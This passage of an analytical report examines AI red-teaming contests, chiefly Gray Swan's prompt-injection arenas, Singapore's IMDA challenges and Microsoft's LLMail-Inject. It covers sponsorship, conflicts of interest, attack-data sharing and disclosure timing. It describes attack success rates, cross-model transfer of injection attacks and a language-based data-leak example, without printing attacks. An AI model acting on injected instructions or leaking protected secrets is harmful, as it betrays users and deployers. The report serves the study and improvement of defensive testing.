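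Kennedy and colleagues argue that public bodies should take part in red-teaming exercises because most people who can do expert red teaming at scale work for AI companies. They think a public partner helps civil society keep some influence over what testers look for and gives smaller companies tests they might not manage alone. Some of them work for Humane Intelligence, and one works for a government agency that ran a similar contest, so they have an interest in the model they recommend. Their argument fits the NIST pilot, where a public body chose the scenarios, better than it fits the later Gray Swan arena, where public bodies commented on them.

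Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has gone further than the American and British bodies by running contests itself. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes the first, which opened in November 2024 with 54 experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries. They tried to make models produce biased stereotypes. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that the models were Claude, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION. Beforehand, IMDA and partner institutes had held online workshops for experts to define how such stereotypes differ from country to country, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*.

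The second contest was closer to an agent arena. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract "flags", secrets that simulated apps were supposed to protect. Success meant obtaining a flag. Judges have little to decide under this kind of scoring because a participant either has the correct flag or doesn't, though the organiser still has to rule on whether the method was allowed. It works well for leaks but would be harder to use for an email assistant that hides an important message, where someone has to decide whether the reply misled the user.

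IMDA used the contest to study a regional problem. In one comparison, a participant needed 1.09 hours to get data from an app in English, while the same app disclosed its data immediately in Khmer. One example doesn't show how large the difference usually is, but an organiser that tested only in English would have missed it. IMDA's Darshini Ramiah, a co-author of Kennedy and colleagues' paper, said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that many safety evaluations focus on English even though companies increasingly deploy AI in other languages.

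Other governments joined in 2026 with smaller roles. Japan's AI Safety Institute was one of 14 partner institutes, and the French and South Korean institutes sent observers. Google and AI Singapore supported the contest as model developers, and AI Singapore was also a partner institute. In a report published by IMDA, apparently on the same contest, the technology company Terra Systems says that the challenge design and analysis draw on its own experience. Singapore's contests therefore have some of the same overlapping roles as Gray Swan's, although a government agency is in charge. They also seem to rely more on invited experts than on open sign-up.

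### The authority of an institute's name

An institute's name can make people trust findings that the institute didn't make. Gray Swan used UK AISI's reputation in this way from the start. A launch advertisement, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, promised "neutral judging" and named UK AISI as a guarantee of fairness. On the rules page, Gray Swan wrote that the institutes' impartiality ensured no bias for or against particular models. Impartial judges can make the verdicts fairer, but they don't make the whole comparison fair, because the ranking also depended on which models entered, which settings they used and when they joined.

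UK AISI has in turn claimed some of the credit. In a list of the institute's achievements, its director, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, includes a red-teaming exercise with Gray Swan that "identified 62,000 vulnerabilities across sectors". But 62,000 is the number of breaks. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were at most 968 combinations to break, so the average was about

62,000 ÷ 968 ≈ 64 breaks per combination.

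Two breaks of the same combination can exploit different weaknesses, so the number of distinct weaknesses could exceed 968. However, the paper on the contest describes attacks that participants reused with minimal changes across models and scenarios, so the number must be far below 62,000. Readers may be less likely to question the 62,000 figure when it comes from a government.

Something similar happened after the DEF CON event. Mislove wrote that the event had demonstrated the value of external red teaming for finding new risks, but noted in the same article that the organisers were still analysing the results. He may well have been right, but the White House endorsed the method before the evidence was available.

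UK AISI's judging in 2025 limited what Gray Swan and the developers could do. Without it, Gray Swan would have made the final decision on disputed breaks while selling its services to AI companies, and a developer could have pressed it for a favourable decision. UK AISI also has reasons to stay on good terms with developers, including the research partnerships with several of them that Beaumont describes, but it doesn't depend on them for revenue as Gray Swan does.

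This is a good reply for the 2025 verdicts, and participants with rejected breaks benefited most. It would be stronger if Gray Swan or UK AISI published the number of appeals, the share that succeeded and the calibration results. It doesn't apply to the later arena, where no institute is known to have judged anything. Instead, institute employees co-wrote the paper and could object to conclusions that the data didn't support. That makes the analysis more credible but gives readers little reason to trust the individual verdicts more.

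The institutes' involvement can also change from one contest to the next. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summary of its October 2026 relaunch credits the prize pool to the company and "leading AI labs" and doesn't mention a government institute. UK AISI or CAISI may still have helped, but the 2025 judging arrangements aren't evidence that either did.

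## Who pays for arenas and what the payers receive

Gray Swan publishes the size of its prize pools and usually names the sponsors, but it doesn't publish how much each sponsor pays.

### The 2025 prize money

Gray Swan first offered "$130K+" in prizes and giveaways for the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. Its launch advertisement, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, named OpenAI as co-sponsor and UK AISI as a supporter. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also became sponsors while the contest was running. In *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*, Gray Swan credited their sponsorship with raising the prize pool to $170,000. The final pool was $171,800.

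In the published results, Gray Swan thanked UK AISI as main sponsor and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and unnamed "other labs" as co-sponsors. The growth of the pool gives a rough idea of what the late sponsors added:

$171,800 − $130,000 = $41,800,

or about a quarter of the total. The true sum could be lower, because the opening offer was a minimum, or higher, because that offer included five Apple laptops as well as cash.

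UK AISI and OpenAI presumably paid most of the rest, in unknown proportions. The title "main sponsor" suggests that UK AISI paid the most, but it may also reflect staff time spent on judging. The US AI Safety Institute probably paid nothing. When Gray Swan announced it as co-judge, the list of supporters contained only UK AISI and the three named developers.

### The $40,000 arena and the $300,000 relaunch

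The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had $40,000 in prizes, the same amount Gray Swan awarded in its first contest in 2024. Dziemian and colleagues credit UK AISI and unnamed "frontier labs" with sponsoring it, but don't say how much any sponsor gave. The most likely candidates for the labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, which Gray Swan listed as general sponsors of its arena on the page for another contest that autumn.

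Gray Swan relaunched the arena in October 2026 with a much larger prize pool, offering $300,000 in the opening contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black (IPI Black). Kahn names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Reflection AI had no model in either of the earlier contests. In its headline, Gray Swan describes the prize pool as offered by itself and the labs, so it may have contributed some of the money.

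Kahn reports that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. A person had to control each agent under test, and Gray Swan would bar anyone who ignored an agent doing things it shouldn't. Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model Beam was a target and that participants attacked models inside "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in real products.

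| Contest | Prize pool | Named sponsors | Individual shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge (2025) | $171,800 | UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Not public |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | $40,000 | UK AISI; developers unnamed | Not public |
| IPI Black (October 2026) | $300,000 | Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI | Not public |
| Microsoft's LLMail-Inject (December 2024) | $10,000 | Microsoft | Microsoft was the only sponsor |

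### The price of a break

Dividing the prize pools by the number of breaks gives

$171,800 ÷ 62,000 ≈ $2.77 in 2025, and

$40,000 ÷ 8,648 ≈ $4.63 in the later arena.

Attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate in both contests, so most of the difference comes from the price per attempt, which rose from about 9.5 cents to 14.7 cents. Participants in the later contest usually had to conceal their attacks, which may have slowed them down. Dziemian and colleagues also removed duplicate attacks before counting. If the 2025 total includes duplicates, the actual gap between the two prices is smaller.

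Both prize pools average about $86 per participant, but few people received close to that. The 161 winners in 2025 were about 8% of participants, and the top ten on the leaderboard shared roughly $53,700, or 31% of the money. Under the Gray Swan rules, anyone who had earned less than $100 carried the balance over to a later contest instead of being paid. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5* profiles a security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year.

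The average also hides large differences between models. If every attempt in the later arena carries an equal share of the prize pool, then

cost per break = cost per attempt ÷ attack success rate.

This gives $0.147 ÷ 0.085 ≈ $1.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.147 ÷ 0.005 ≈ $29 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic got fewer successful attacks for the money, but each was probably worth more. The 44 saved attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the saved attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5.

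A contest costs more than its prizes because someone also has to pay to run the models. The 2025 contest involved 1.8 million attempts, some of which required several tool calls. At an assumed 10 cents per attempt, the computing would have cost $180,000, more than the prizes. At 1 cent, it would have cost $18,000. Gray Swan doesn't state in its published accounts who paid for the computing, and developers may have given free access to their own models. The price per break also excludes the cost of the staff who built the scenarios, ran the platform and heard appeals.

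Participants also contributed a great deal of unpaid time. If an average attempt took one minute, the 2025 contest took 30,000 hours of work, and the prizes averaged about $5.70 an hour. A sponsor could hardly hire security testers at that rate. The prize pool was also fixed in advance, so sponsors paid no more in prizes when participants found more breaks.

### What a sponsor gets

The attacks are probably the most useful thing a developer receives. In 2025 Gray Swan promised its co-sponsoring developers the full attack dataset, which they could use to build tests for their next models. If that promise covered every model, a co-sponsor could also study attacks on its competitors' products. In the later arena, participating developers received only the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones.

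Sponsors also get publicity. Gray Swan listed the 2025 sponsors at the top of the rules page, next to the prize pool. By sponsoring IPI Black, Reflection appeared in the press alongside three much better-known developers. Reflection also described the contest in its technical report as the largest and most realistic of its kind, which is good advertising for Gray Swan too.

A developer may also get a good score to quote. Anthropic's models had the three lowest attack success rates among the 22 models in 2025 and the lowest in the later arena. But a sponsor can also get a bad score. OpenAI's o3-mini came 16th in 2025, and 19th when set to reason for longer. Amazon helped design the later arena's scenarios, and 51% of the saved attacks then worked on its Nova 1 Premier, the second-highest rate among the models tested.

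### Gray Swan's business

Some of the developers that Gray Swan ranks are also its customers. Besides private arenas and the automated attacker Shade, it sells Cygnal, which monitors agents while they run and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's policies. The press release *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of the company's platform. It also reports that the company has more than 20 customers and that 11 recent system cards cite it. Gray Swan doesn't publish what its customers pay.

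Wing Venture Capital and Madrona led a $40 million investment round announced in a May 2026 press release. Obvious Ventures, Snowflake Ventures, Hudson River Trading, Samsung Next and Magarac Venture Partners also took part. None of these investors made a model in the two main contests.

The $300,000 prize pool of IPI Black is less than 1% of the sum Gray Swan raised, so a developer would now gain little influence over the company by threatening to withdraw its prize money. Threatening to cancel a testing contract could be more effective. Prize money probably mattered more in March 2025, more than a year before the investment.

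Gray Swan also has a reason not to flatter developers, because it sells protection and benefits when customers learn that every model can be broken. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better-trained models aren't enough and that deployed agents need defences around the model, a broad category that includes Gray Swan's product, Cygnal. Their data support this, since all 13 models broke and many attacks transferred between them. The defences they cite as examples are published designs that limit what an agent can do, not Cygnal.

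The contests also supply Gray Swan with material for its products. Link describes the Arena as the source of more than one million attack records, which the company uses to train the models behind Cygnal and Shade. Yet the 2025 contest rules stated that "Gray Swan doesn't train our defenses on your attacks".

The two statements may be compatible. Gray Swan has run many other contests and could have collected a million records without using the 2025 data. The promise also covered only defences, so it wouldn't prevent the company from training Shade, an attack tool. Or Gray Swan may have changed its policy for later contests. Participants can't tell which explanation is right unless Gray Swan publishes which contests supplied the training data.

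### The founders' other positions

Zico Kolter, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Gray Swan, has the most significant outside position, a seat on OpenAI's board that he took in August 2024. OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University, where he is a professor, both disclosed at the time that he was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. A month later OpenAI named him chair of its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune (2024). He is also a co-author of the papers on both contests.

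Kolter stayed on when OpenAI reorganised in autumn 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he would sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and could observe all meetings of the company's board. He therefore has a role in overseeing safety at OpenAI, which has sponsored Gray Swan's contests, uses its products and appears in its rankings.

It isn't publicly clear whether Kolter recuses himself when OpenAI makes decisions about Gray Swan, or when Gray Swan evaluates OpenAI's models. When another board member, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation stated that he would recuse himself because of his post as a senior technical adviser.

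The rankings show no obvious sign that Kolter's position helped OpenAI. Anthropic's models came first in both contests, and several of OpenAI's did poorly in 2025. This is fairly weak evidence, because nobody knows what scores OpenAI's models would have received from an organiser with no ties to the company.

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the 2025 paper, no longer has a financial stake in Gray Swan. He also works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California. On 19 July 2024, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan and suggested that the company could profit from the audits the bill would require. Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) denied that it would do such audits and announced that Hendrycks was giving up his entire stake but staying on as an unpaid adviser. He divested in response to the dispute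 about the bill, before the company's first public contest.

Some ties arise because the field is small. Javier Rando, for example, helped organise Microsoft's LLMail-Inject while at ETH Zurich. Later, as an Anthropic employee, he co-authored the paper on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

### Microsoft's contest

Microsoft sponsored LLMail-Inject, led its organisation and had developed several of the defences under attack. Researchers from ETH Zurich and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria helped run the contest. It opened on 9 December 2024 and was due to end on 20 January, but Microsoft extended it into February. The top four teams won $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

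Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* describes 40 levels, each with its own combination of email scenario, language model and defence. One of the defences, PromptShield, came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Another, TaskTracker, looks for signs inside the model that it has drifted from the user's request. Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the contest's main organisers, was first author of the TaskTracker paper.

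Microsoft therefore had an interest in the outcome, and under the official rules its decisions were final. But much of the judging was automatic. For instance, the system checked whether the assistant had retrieved the attacker's email, whether the defence had missed it and whether the assistant had made the forbidden tool call. These checks left less room for verdicts that favoured Microsoft than judging the wording of a reply would have.

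The scoring also drew participants towards the strongest defences. The first team to solve a level started with 40,000 points, and later teams with somewhat less. Microsoft then multiplied every team's score for that level by 0.85 for each team that had solved it. If only one team succeeded, it kept

40,000 × 0.85 = 34,000 points.

If ten teams succeeded, the first of them kept only

40,000 × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 7,900 points.

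In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, breaking the weakest model counted as much on the leaderboard as breaking the strongest.

Microsoft also took a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the entries commercially, including in marketing, though it later published the data. The winning teams got more credit than most arena participants do, because several of their members co-wrote *LLMail-Inject*. Microsoft's conflict of interest is easy to see because it held most of the roles. It is harder to tell who might have influence in Gray Swan's contests, where several companies pay undisclosed amounts.

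### How money could influence a contest

Sponsors could affect which models are tested. Gray Swan also tests models whose developers take no part, so payment isn't required, but a sponsor may find it easier to enter its newest model. Reflection joined IPI Black as a sponsor and entered Beam, and it isn't clear whether Gray Swan would have included Beam without the sponsorship. Anthropic proposed the later arena, where its newest model was also a target.

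Sponsors might also influence a ranking through the choice of scenarios, which can change the ranking even if every verdict is correct. The eight scenarios with a graphical screen made Gemini 2.5 Pro look considerably worse. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as collaborators on the scenarios but not Google, so it could look as if rivals chose scenarios where Google's model was weak. However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists Google DeepMind among Gray Swan's partners in building the arena, so Google may have had a say too, unless it joined only for later rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse on the graphical scenarios, with an attack success rate of 1.1% compared with 0.6% on those with ordinary tools. A list of the scenarios each developer proposed, including the rejected ones, would be better evidence of sponsor influence than the scores.

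Funders could also use prizes to steer attackers towards a competitor's model. The 2025 rules give some evidence against this, because neither the first-break bounty nor leaderboard points depended on which model was broken.

Sponsors that dislike their results could stop paying, and an organiser that fears this might soften the next contest. So far, poor results don't seem to have driven developers away. Attacks succeeded at the highest rate against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 2025 and against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the later arena, yet both companies helped pay for IPI Black. Gray Swan has also kept repeating the contest. Reflection lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, more than Gray Swan's planned quarterly schedule would have produced.

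OpenAI sponsored the 2025 challenge but isn't among the sponsors that Kahn names for IPI Black. He doesn't explain why, but he does say that Gray Swan helps OpenAI test models before release.

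## Who receives the attacks and when the public learns of them

After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan gave all the attack data to the two government institutes and part of it to participating developers. The public received the test environment and 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Those attacks had failed on every closed model (one that nobody outside the company that developed it can download).

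Dziemian gave a reason for each level of access when announcing the results.

| Recipient | Data | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | All attacks | To run the complete benchmark on their own |
| Participating developers | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models | To train defences, while the remaining attacks stay secret for later tests |
| The public | Scenarios, judging system and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL | To test defences on any model without endangering closed ones |

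It isn't clear when the institutes got their copies of the data. Dziemian wrote in March 2026 that Gray Swan had shared it with both, but CAISI wrote in its post about the same paper that it "will" receive data. The handover was probably around the time of publication. CAISI had already helped with the analysis, so its staff may have worked with some of the data earlier.

### The attacks that developers don't get

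Gray Swan withholds part of the data because a developer could otherwise train its next model on every attack in the benchmark. A good score would then show only that the model resists those attacks. This reason is sound, but the withheld attacks include some that developers badly need.

The saved attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also worked often on every other model. Under Gray Swan's rule, Anthropic receives these attacks but OpenAI doesn't, so OpenAI can't use them to fix its own models.

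Developers instead receive the attacks made against open-weight models, but these are of little use to the companies with the strongest models. For example, only 1% of the saved attacks on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 25% to 64% on the weaker models.

A strong model also yields less data of its own. Multiplying attempts by success rates gives

12,000 × 0.005 = 60 breaks for Claude Opus 4.5, and

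19,600 × 0.085 ≈ 1,670 breaks for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A developer that receives 60 attacks will find it harder to train a general defence than one that receives 1,670, although it also has less to fix.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba probably weren't given any of the attacks, since they don't seem to have taken part. Competitors that did take part received the attacks on all three companies' models. Gray Swan may have reasoned that secrecy does little to protect an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and search for attacks in private. That reasoning would support sharing the attacks widely, with the model's own developer as much as with anyone else.

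The secret part of the benchmark is also not fully secret, because attacks in it can closely resemble attacks that developers receive. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, built on a single template, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that receives some versions of the template can train against them and will probably do better on the versions it never received. Gray Swan could prevent this by giving a developer either all the versions of a template or none. However, withholding all of them would leave the developer's model open to an attack that Gray Swan knows about.

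The government institutes could help here, because they have the whole dataset and don't sell a competing model. For example, UK AISI could warn OpenAI about an attack on Claude that also works on GPT-5.1. Neither Dziemian nor CAISI mentions whether the institutes may share attacks this way. If they may not, Gray Swan is the only body that can warn every affected developer.

### What the public can do with the released material

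The 95 public attacks are about 1.1% of the breaks in the contest and 3.5% of the 2,679 that Gray Swan saved for its benchmark. An outside researcher can use the scenarios and the judging system to test any model with new attacks, but can't repeat Gray Swan's comparison of the 13 models, which requires the other 2,584 saved attacks.

Gray Swan chose these 95 because they had failed on every closed model, but a single failure is weak evidence that an attack is harmless, since attacks often fail even on models they have broken before. Suppose that an attack has a 10% chance of working on each of the ten closed models in the rerun, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it fails on all ten is

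0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

So some of the 95 may well work on closed models occasionally. The danger is probably small, since attackers can find better material elsewhere. Still, repeating the test a few times would have made the claim much stronger.

Microsoft, by contrast, released the code and full dataset from the LLMail-Inject contest. The dataset contains 208,095 unique submissions from 839 participants, more than two thousand times as many attacks as Gray Swan published. Microsoft said the data would let it and others evaluate existing defences and develop new ones.

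The release included attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and on defences from Microsoft's own research and products. The public would have received neither set of attacks under Gray Swan's rule. The release also included failed attempts, which researchers need to find out why one attack works and a similar one doesn't.

Microsoft risked less by publishing its contest's attacks. The contest used a simulated email service and two fairly small models, whereas Gray Swan's targets included the newest models of several companies. Microsoft also didn't need to preserve a benchmark for future rankings. Anyone can now train a defence on the LLMail-Inject data, so a high score on those attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. But outsiders can check Microsoft's analysis against the submissions, which they can't do for either of Gray Swan's analyses.

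### The benchmark from the 2025 challenge

In 2025, Gray Swan promised its co-sponsors the full attack dataset, but the public got no comparable collection. Gray Swan built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from 4,700 of the attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* is inconsistent about how open ART would be. Its abstract and conclusion mention releasing the benchmark. In the body, Zou, Lin and colleagues say they plan to publish the "test cases" together with a private leaderboard, and later that they intend to maintain ART itself as a private leaderboard. These plans are compatible if "test cases" means the scenarios and not the attacks.

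The paper contains five of the 44 scenarios, including the agents' instructions and tools, along with shortened examples of a few successful attacks. Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published the 4,700 attacks. Keeping them private makes sense for a leaderboard, and the paper cites overfitting and misuse as reasons.

The co-sponsors were promised the full dataset from which Gray Swan selected the ART attacks. If a co-sponsor trained a new model on that dataset, the model would have an advantage on ART over models from developers that hadn't paid. There is no public evidence that any co-sponsor did this, but a developer that can test a model on an attack can usually train on it too.

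The later arena's rule looks like a correction. Gray Swan gave developers only part of the data, so no participating developer could train on the remaining attacks. It also gave the public a working copy of the test environment, which is a clear improvement on five printed examples.

### How long publication took

The dates for the 2025 challenge are well documented.

| Step | Date | Days after closing |
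|---|---|---|
| Contest closes | 6 April 2025 | 0 |
| Participants may share their attacks | 6 May | 30 |
| First results, with 15 of 22 models named | 9 May | 33 |
| Paper | 28 July | 113 |

The rules required participants to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the contest. They could therefore publish from 6 May, but they did not learn until 9 May which models they had attacked, for example that Aldebaran was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

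The first results gave each model's attack success rate but few details about the attacks. Gray Swan promised a paper and a longer article for May, and the paper came about two months late. A version of it later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

A delay in publication matters more for scores than for attack techniques. A score loses most of its use once the developer replaces the model it describes, and publishing it early barely helps attackers. Gray Swan could therefore publish scores within days and hold the attacks back for longer. In practice, it also needed time to settle appeals and ask developers whether it could name their models.

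The gap between the later arena's close and the announcement of its results is uncertain because the closing date isn't public. Gray Swan announced the results on 18 March 2026. That was at least 49 days after the contest closed if it closed by 28 January, and nearly 16 weeks after if it closed in late November. The contest's embargo isn't documented either, but it was probably 30 days, as in Gray Swan's other contests from that period.

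By the time the results came out, Anthropic had replaced Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the ranking. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026), a weekly digest, dates the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 February, 41 days before the results were announced. Someone choosing a model in March could learn how Opus 4.5 had done against public attackers, but not how Opus 4.6 would do.

### Whether the quarterly updates appeared

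The contests behind Gray Swan's promised quarterly updates took place. *Last Week in AI Security* reports that a prompt-injection challenge for the first quarter of 2026 was to run until 11 March, with $40,000 in prizes. The challenge's sponsors were UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind.

This was almost certainly a separate contest with the same prize money, because it closed a week before the announcement, too late to be covered by a paper that used scores looked up in January. So people entered the new round before they could read the results of the old one. Reflection's technical report lists further rounds up to August, and the $300,000 contest followed in October.

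Public results came much more slowly. In one of Gray Swan's news lists, the next entry after the March announcement is an August article about how to recognise bad AI security products. A list from early November includes the October relaunch but no new prompt-injection results. These lists are incomplete, so they may omit a smaller update. The company did publish a ranking from its November 2026 contest.

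Gray Swan therefore seems to have kept its promise to hold regular contests, but not its promise to publish an update each quarter. Developers may have received data from the rounds in between. If so, they had several months to act on results their customers couldn't see.

### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

Software security has an older practice for publishing flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, who confirms it and prepares a patch, a small update that removes the flaw. The finder and the maker then publish at an agreed time, so that users know they need the update.

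The finder normally sets a deadline, because a maker that fears embarrassment could otherwise delay forever. The usual limit is 90 days, largely because of Project Zero, a security research team at Google. If the maker releases a patch within the 90 days, Project Zero generally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install it.

Gray Swan's embargo has a different purpose, though it looks similar. Under its 2025 rules, attacks had to stay private until 30 days after the contest ended, whether or not the developer had acted on them. That meant 59 days for an attack submitted on the opening day and 30 for one submitted on the last evening. During the contest, secrecy mainly stopped participants from copying each other, and only the 30 days afterwards could serve as time for repairs.

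How much time a developer had before participants could publish depends on when it received the attacks. A developer that served the model through its own interface could have looked for attacks in its logs from the first day, though it would not have had the judges' verdicts. One that waited for Gray Swan's dataset may have received it after participants were free to publish, since the organiser gave no delivery date.

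Participants who find a serious weakness in an anonymised model can't follow the ordinary procedure of telling its developer, because they don't know who the developer is and risk disqualification if they try to find out. Gray Swan has to report the weakness for them. That probably works well for developers that take part, but those that don't may never hear of the attack.

Gray Swan's weekly contest, *Proving Ground*, adds four tasks every Wednesday and leaves the old ones open. Its embargo also lasts until 30 days after "the event ends", but it isn't clear whether "the event" is the week or the whole series. If it's the series, participants may have to keep their attacks private for years.

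In the Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge of late 2025, participants also exploited ordinary software flaws in web applications, networks and open-source programs, sometimes with an AI agent's help. According to the contest page, some tasks would test their "zero-day instincts". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Gray Swan's rules required participants to keep exploits private for 30 days and to report serious flaws in Gray Swan's own systems, but they don't mention the maintainers of the open-source programs. A participant who found a real zero-day and followed only these rules could have published it after 30 days instead of the usual 90. Gray Swan may have planned to inform the maintainers itself.

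### Why the 90-day model fits AI badly

It is hard to say what event should end the embargo early, or what a developer must have done by day 90, mainly because a model may have no separate part to patch. When a programmer forgets to check a password, another programmer can add the check and test that it works. A model follows a malicious instruction because of what it has learned from a huge amount of text, and retraining changes how likely it is to do so. The developer may reduce the success rate from 4% to 1% and still be unable to say that the flaw is gone. An attacker can also reword the attack.

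An attack can also work on several companies' models, a problem that software security has had too. In June 2017, Google's researchers told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws now known as Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from more than one company. The public learned of them about seven months later, in January 2018. The companies needed far more than 90 days to coordinate repairs, even though they knew roughly which products were at risk.

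It is harder to work out whom to warn about an attack on a language model. Gray Swan's reruns show which of its own targets an attack breaks, but not which products built on those targets are at risk. A company that runs an email assistant on someone else's model can add filters or limit the assistant's permissions, but it usually can't retrain the model. People who have downloaded an open-weight model may keep using the old version for years, so a deadline based on the developer's next release does little for them.

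The number of breaks is another obstacle. A software company expects to examine each serious report individually, but nobody could do that for the 62,000 breaks of 2025. Giving the developer a dataset is more practical, but the developer then decides which breaks share a cause and which causes deserve attention, and outsiders cannot tell whether it examined the data.

A deadline for responding to an attack can still be useful, even if the developer can't promise a complete repair. The developer could have 90 days to test the attack, warn its customers and explain what it has changed. This would also suit attacks that work on several models, because each developer could report its own progress without waiting for the slowest.

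### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three recommendations for reporting flaws, a term it uses for a broad range of unsafe or unwanted behaviour, not only security holes. Researchers should file standardised reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers should run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. The field should build a system that passes each report to everyone whose product the flaw may affect.

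Arenas already follow some of these recommendations. They give people permission to attack and a form for submitting results, and their scenarios make it fairly clear what counts as a break. They are furthest from meeting the last recommendation. Under Gray Swan's rule, a break on a closed model goes to that model's developer, even when Gray Swan's own reruns show that other companies' models are vulnerable too.

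The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Its members then included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, so these companies could in principle learn of an arena attack under the agreement. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI, which made four of the 13 models in the later arena, weren't members.

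A public contest had tried out flaw reports in August 2024. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, AI Village held its second Generative Red Team event, this time with a single target, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model OLMo. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event. The 495 participants wrote evaluations, which are small tests, to show that the public needed to be told something about the model's purpose, abilities or dangers, rather than just submitting a reply that the model should have refused.

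A panel from OLMo's own safety programme reviewed the reports, paid for the successful ones and decided how to change the model's documentation. A successful report therefore had a visible result even if nobody retrained the model. A developer can correct a misleading description much faster than it can remove a weakness from the model.

The developer ruled on complaints about its own model, which is an obvious weakness. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) recommends an independent panel for such decisions. UK AISI did similar work when it heard appeals in the 2025 challenge, although it judged single breaks and not broader claims about a model. Reviewing reports is also slow. A panel that spent ten minutes on each of the 62,000 breaks would need more than 10,000 hours.

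An organiser could combine the two methods by grouping similar breaks after a contest and writing one report for each group. Gray Swan has already done this grouping for the later arena and found five families of nearly identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios and on at least five models. Sending five reports to every affected developer would be manageable, but those families contain only 117 of the 2,679 saved attacks, or about 4%. The organiser would still have to send most of the data in bulk or use a looser definition of similarity.

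### What participants give up

People who enter an arena keep the copyright in their attacks but have little control over how the attacks are used. Under the Gray Swan terms in force in June 2025, each entrant gave the company and its partners an "irrevocable, worldwide license" to use and share the entry "for any purpose". The company may have revised the terms since then, but an irrevocable licence would normally still cover attacks submitted under the old ones.

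The terms don't define "partners". The word presumably includes the sponsors and government institutes, and could include a company that buys Gray Swan's products. The terms don't describe the licence as exclusive, so participants can publish or reuse their own attacks after the embargo ends, but they can't demand that Gray Swan or a partner delete the attacks.

The rules for the 2025 challenge were more reassuring because they included Gray Swan's promise not to train its defences on the attacks, although the licence would have allowed it. Participants were relying on a statement on the contest's page that had no end date and no provision for a change in policy. A lawyer might argue that the specific statement limits the general licence, but few participants would sue when only a $100 prize was at stake.

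The promise doesn't appear on the pages for the Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge or the Proving Ground, which suggests that Gray Swan changed its policy during 2025, well before Link advertised that its products were trained on Arena attacks. Gray Swan would have been within its rights to do so, and it broke no promise to participants in those two contests. Participants from the spring of 2025 still have reason to ask whether their attacks are in the training data.

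Participants sometimes provide survey and performance data as well as attacks. In the Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge, participants had to complete a survey before they could receive a prize, so that Gray Swan could measure how much AI agents improved people's hacking. Gray Swan also used data on their methods and performance for research meant to inform developers, businesses and policy discussions. In return, it promised to publish "aggregated findings", which would show participants the overall result but not the underlying data.

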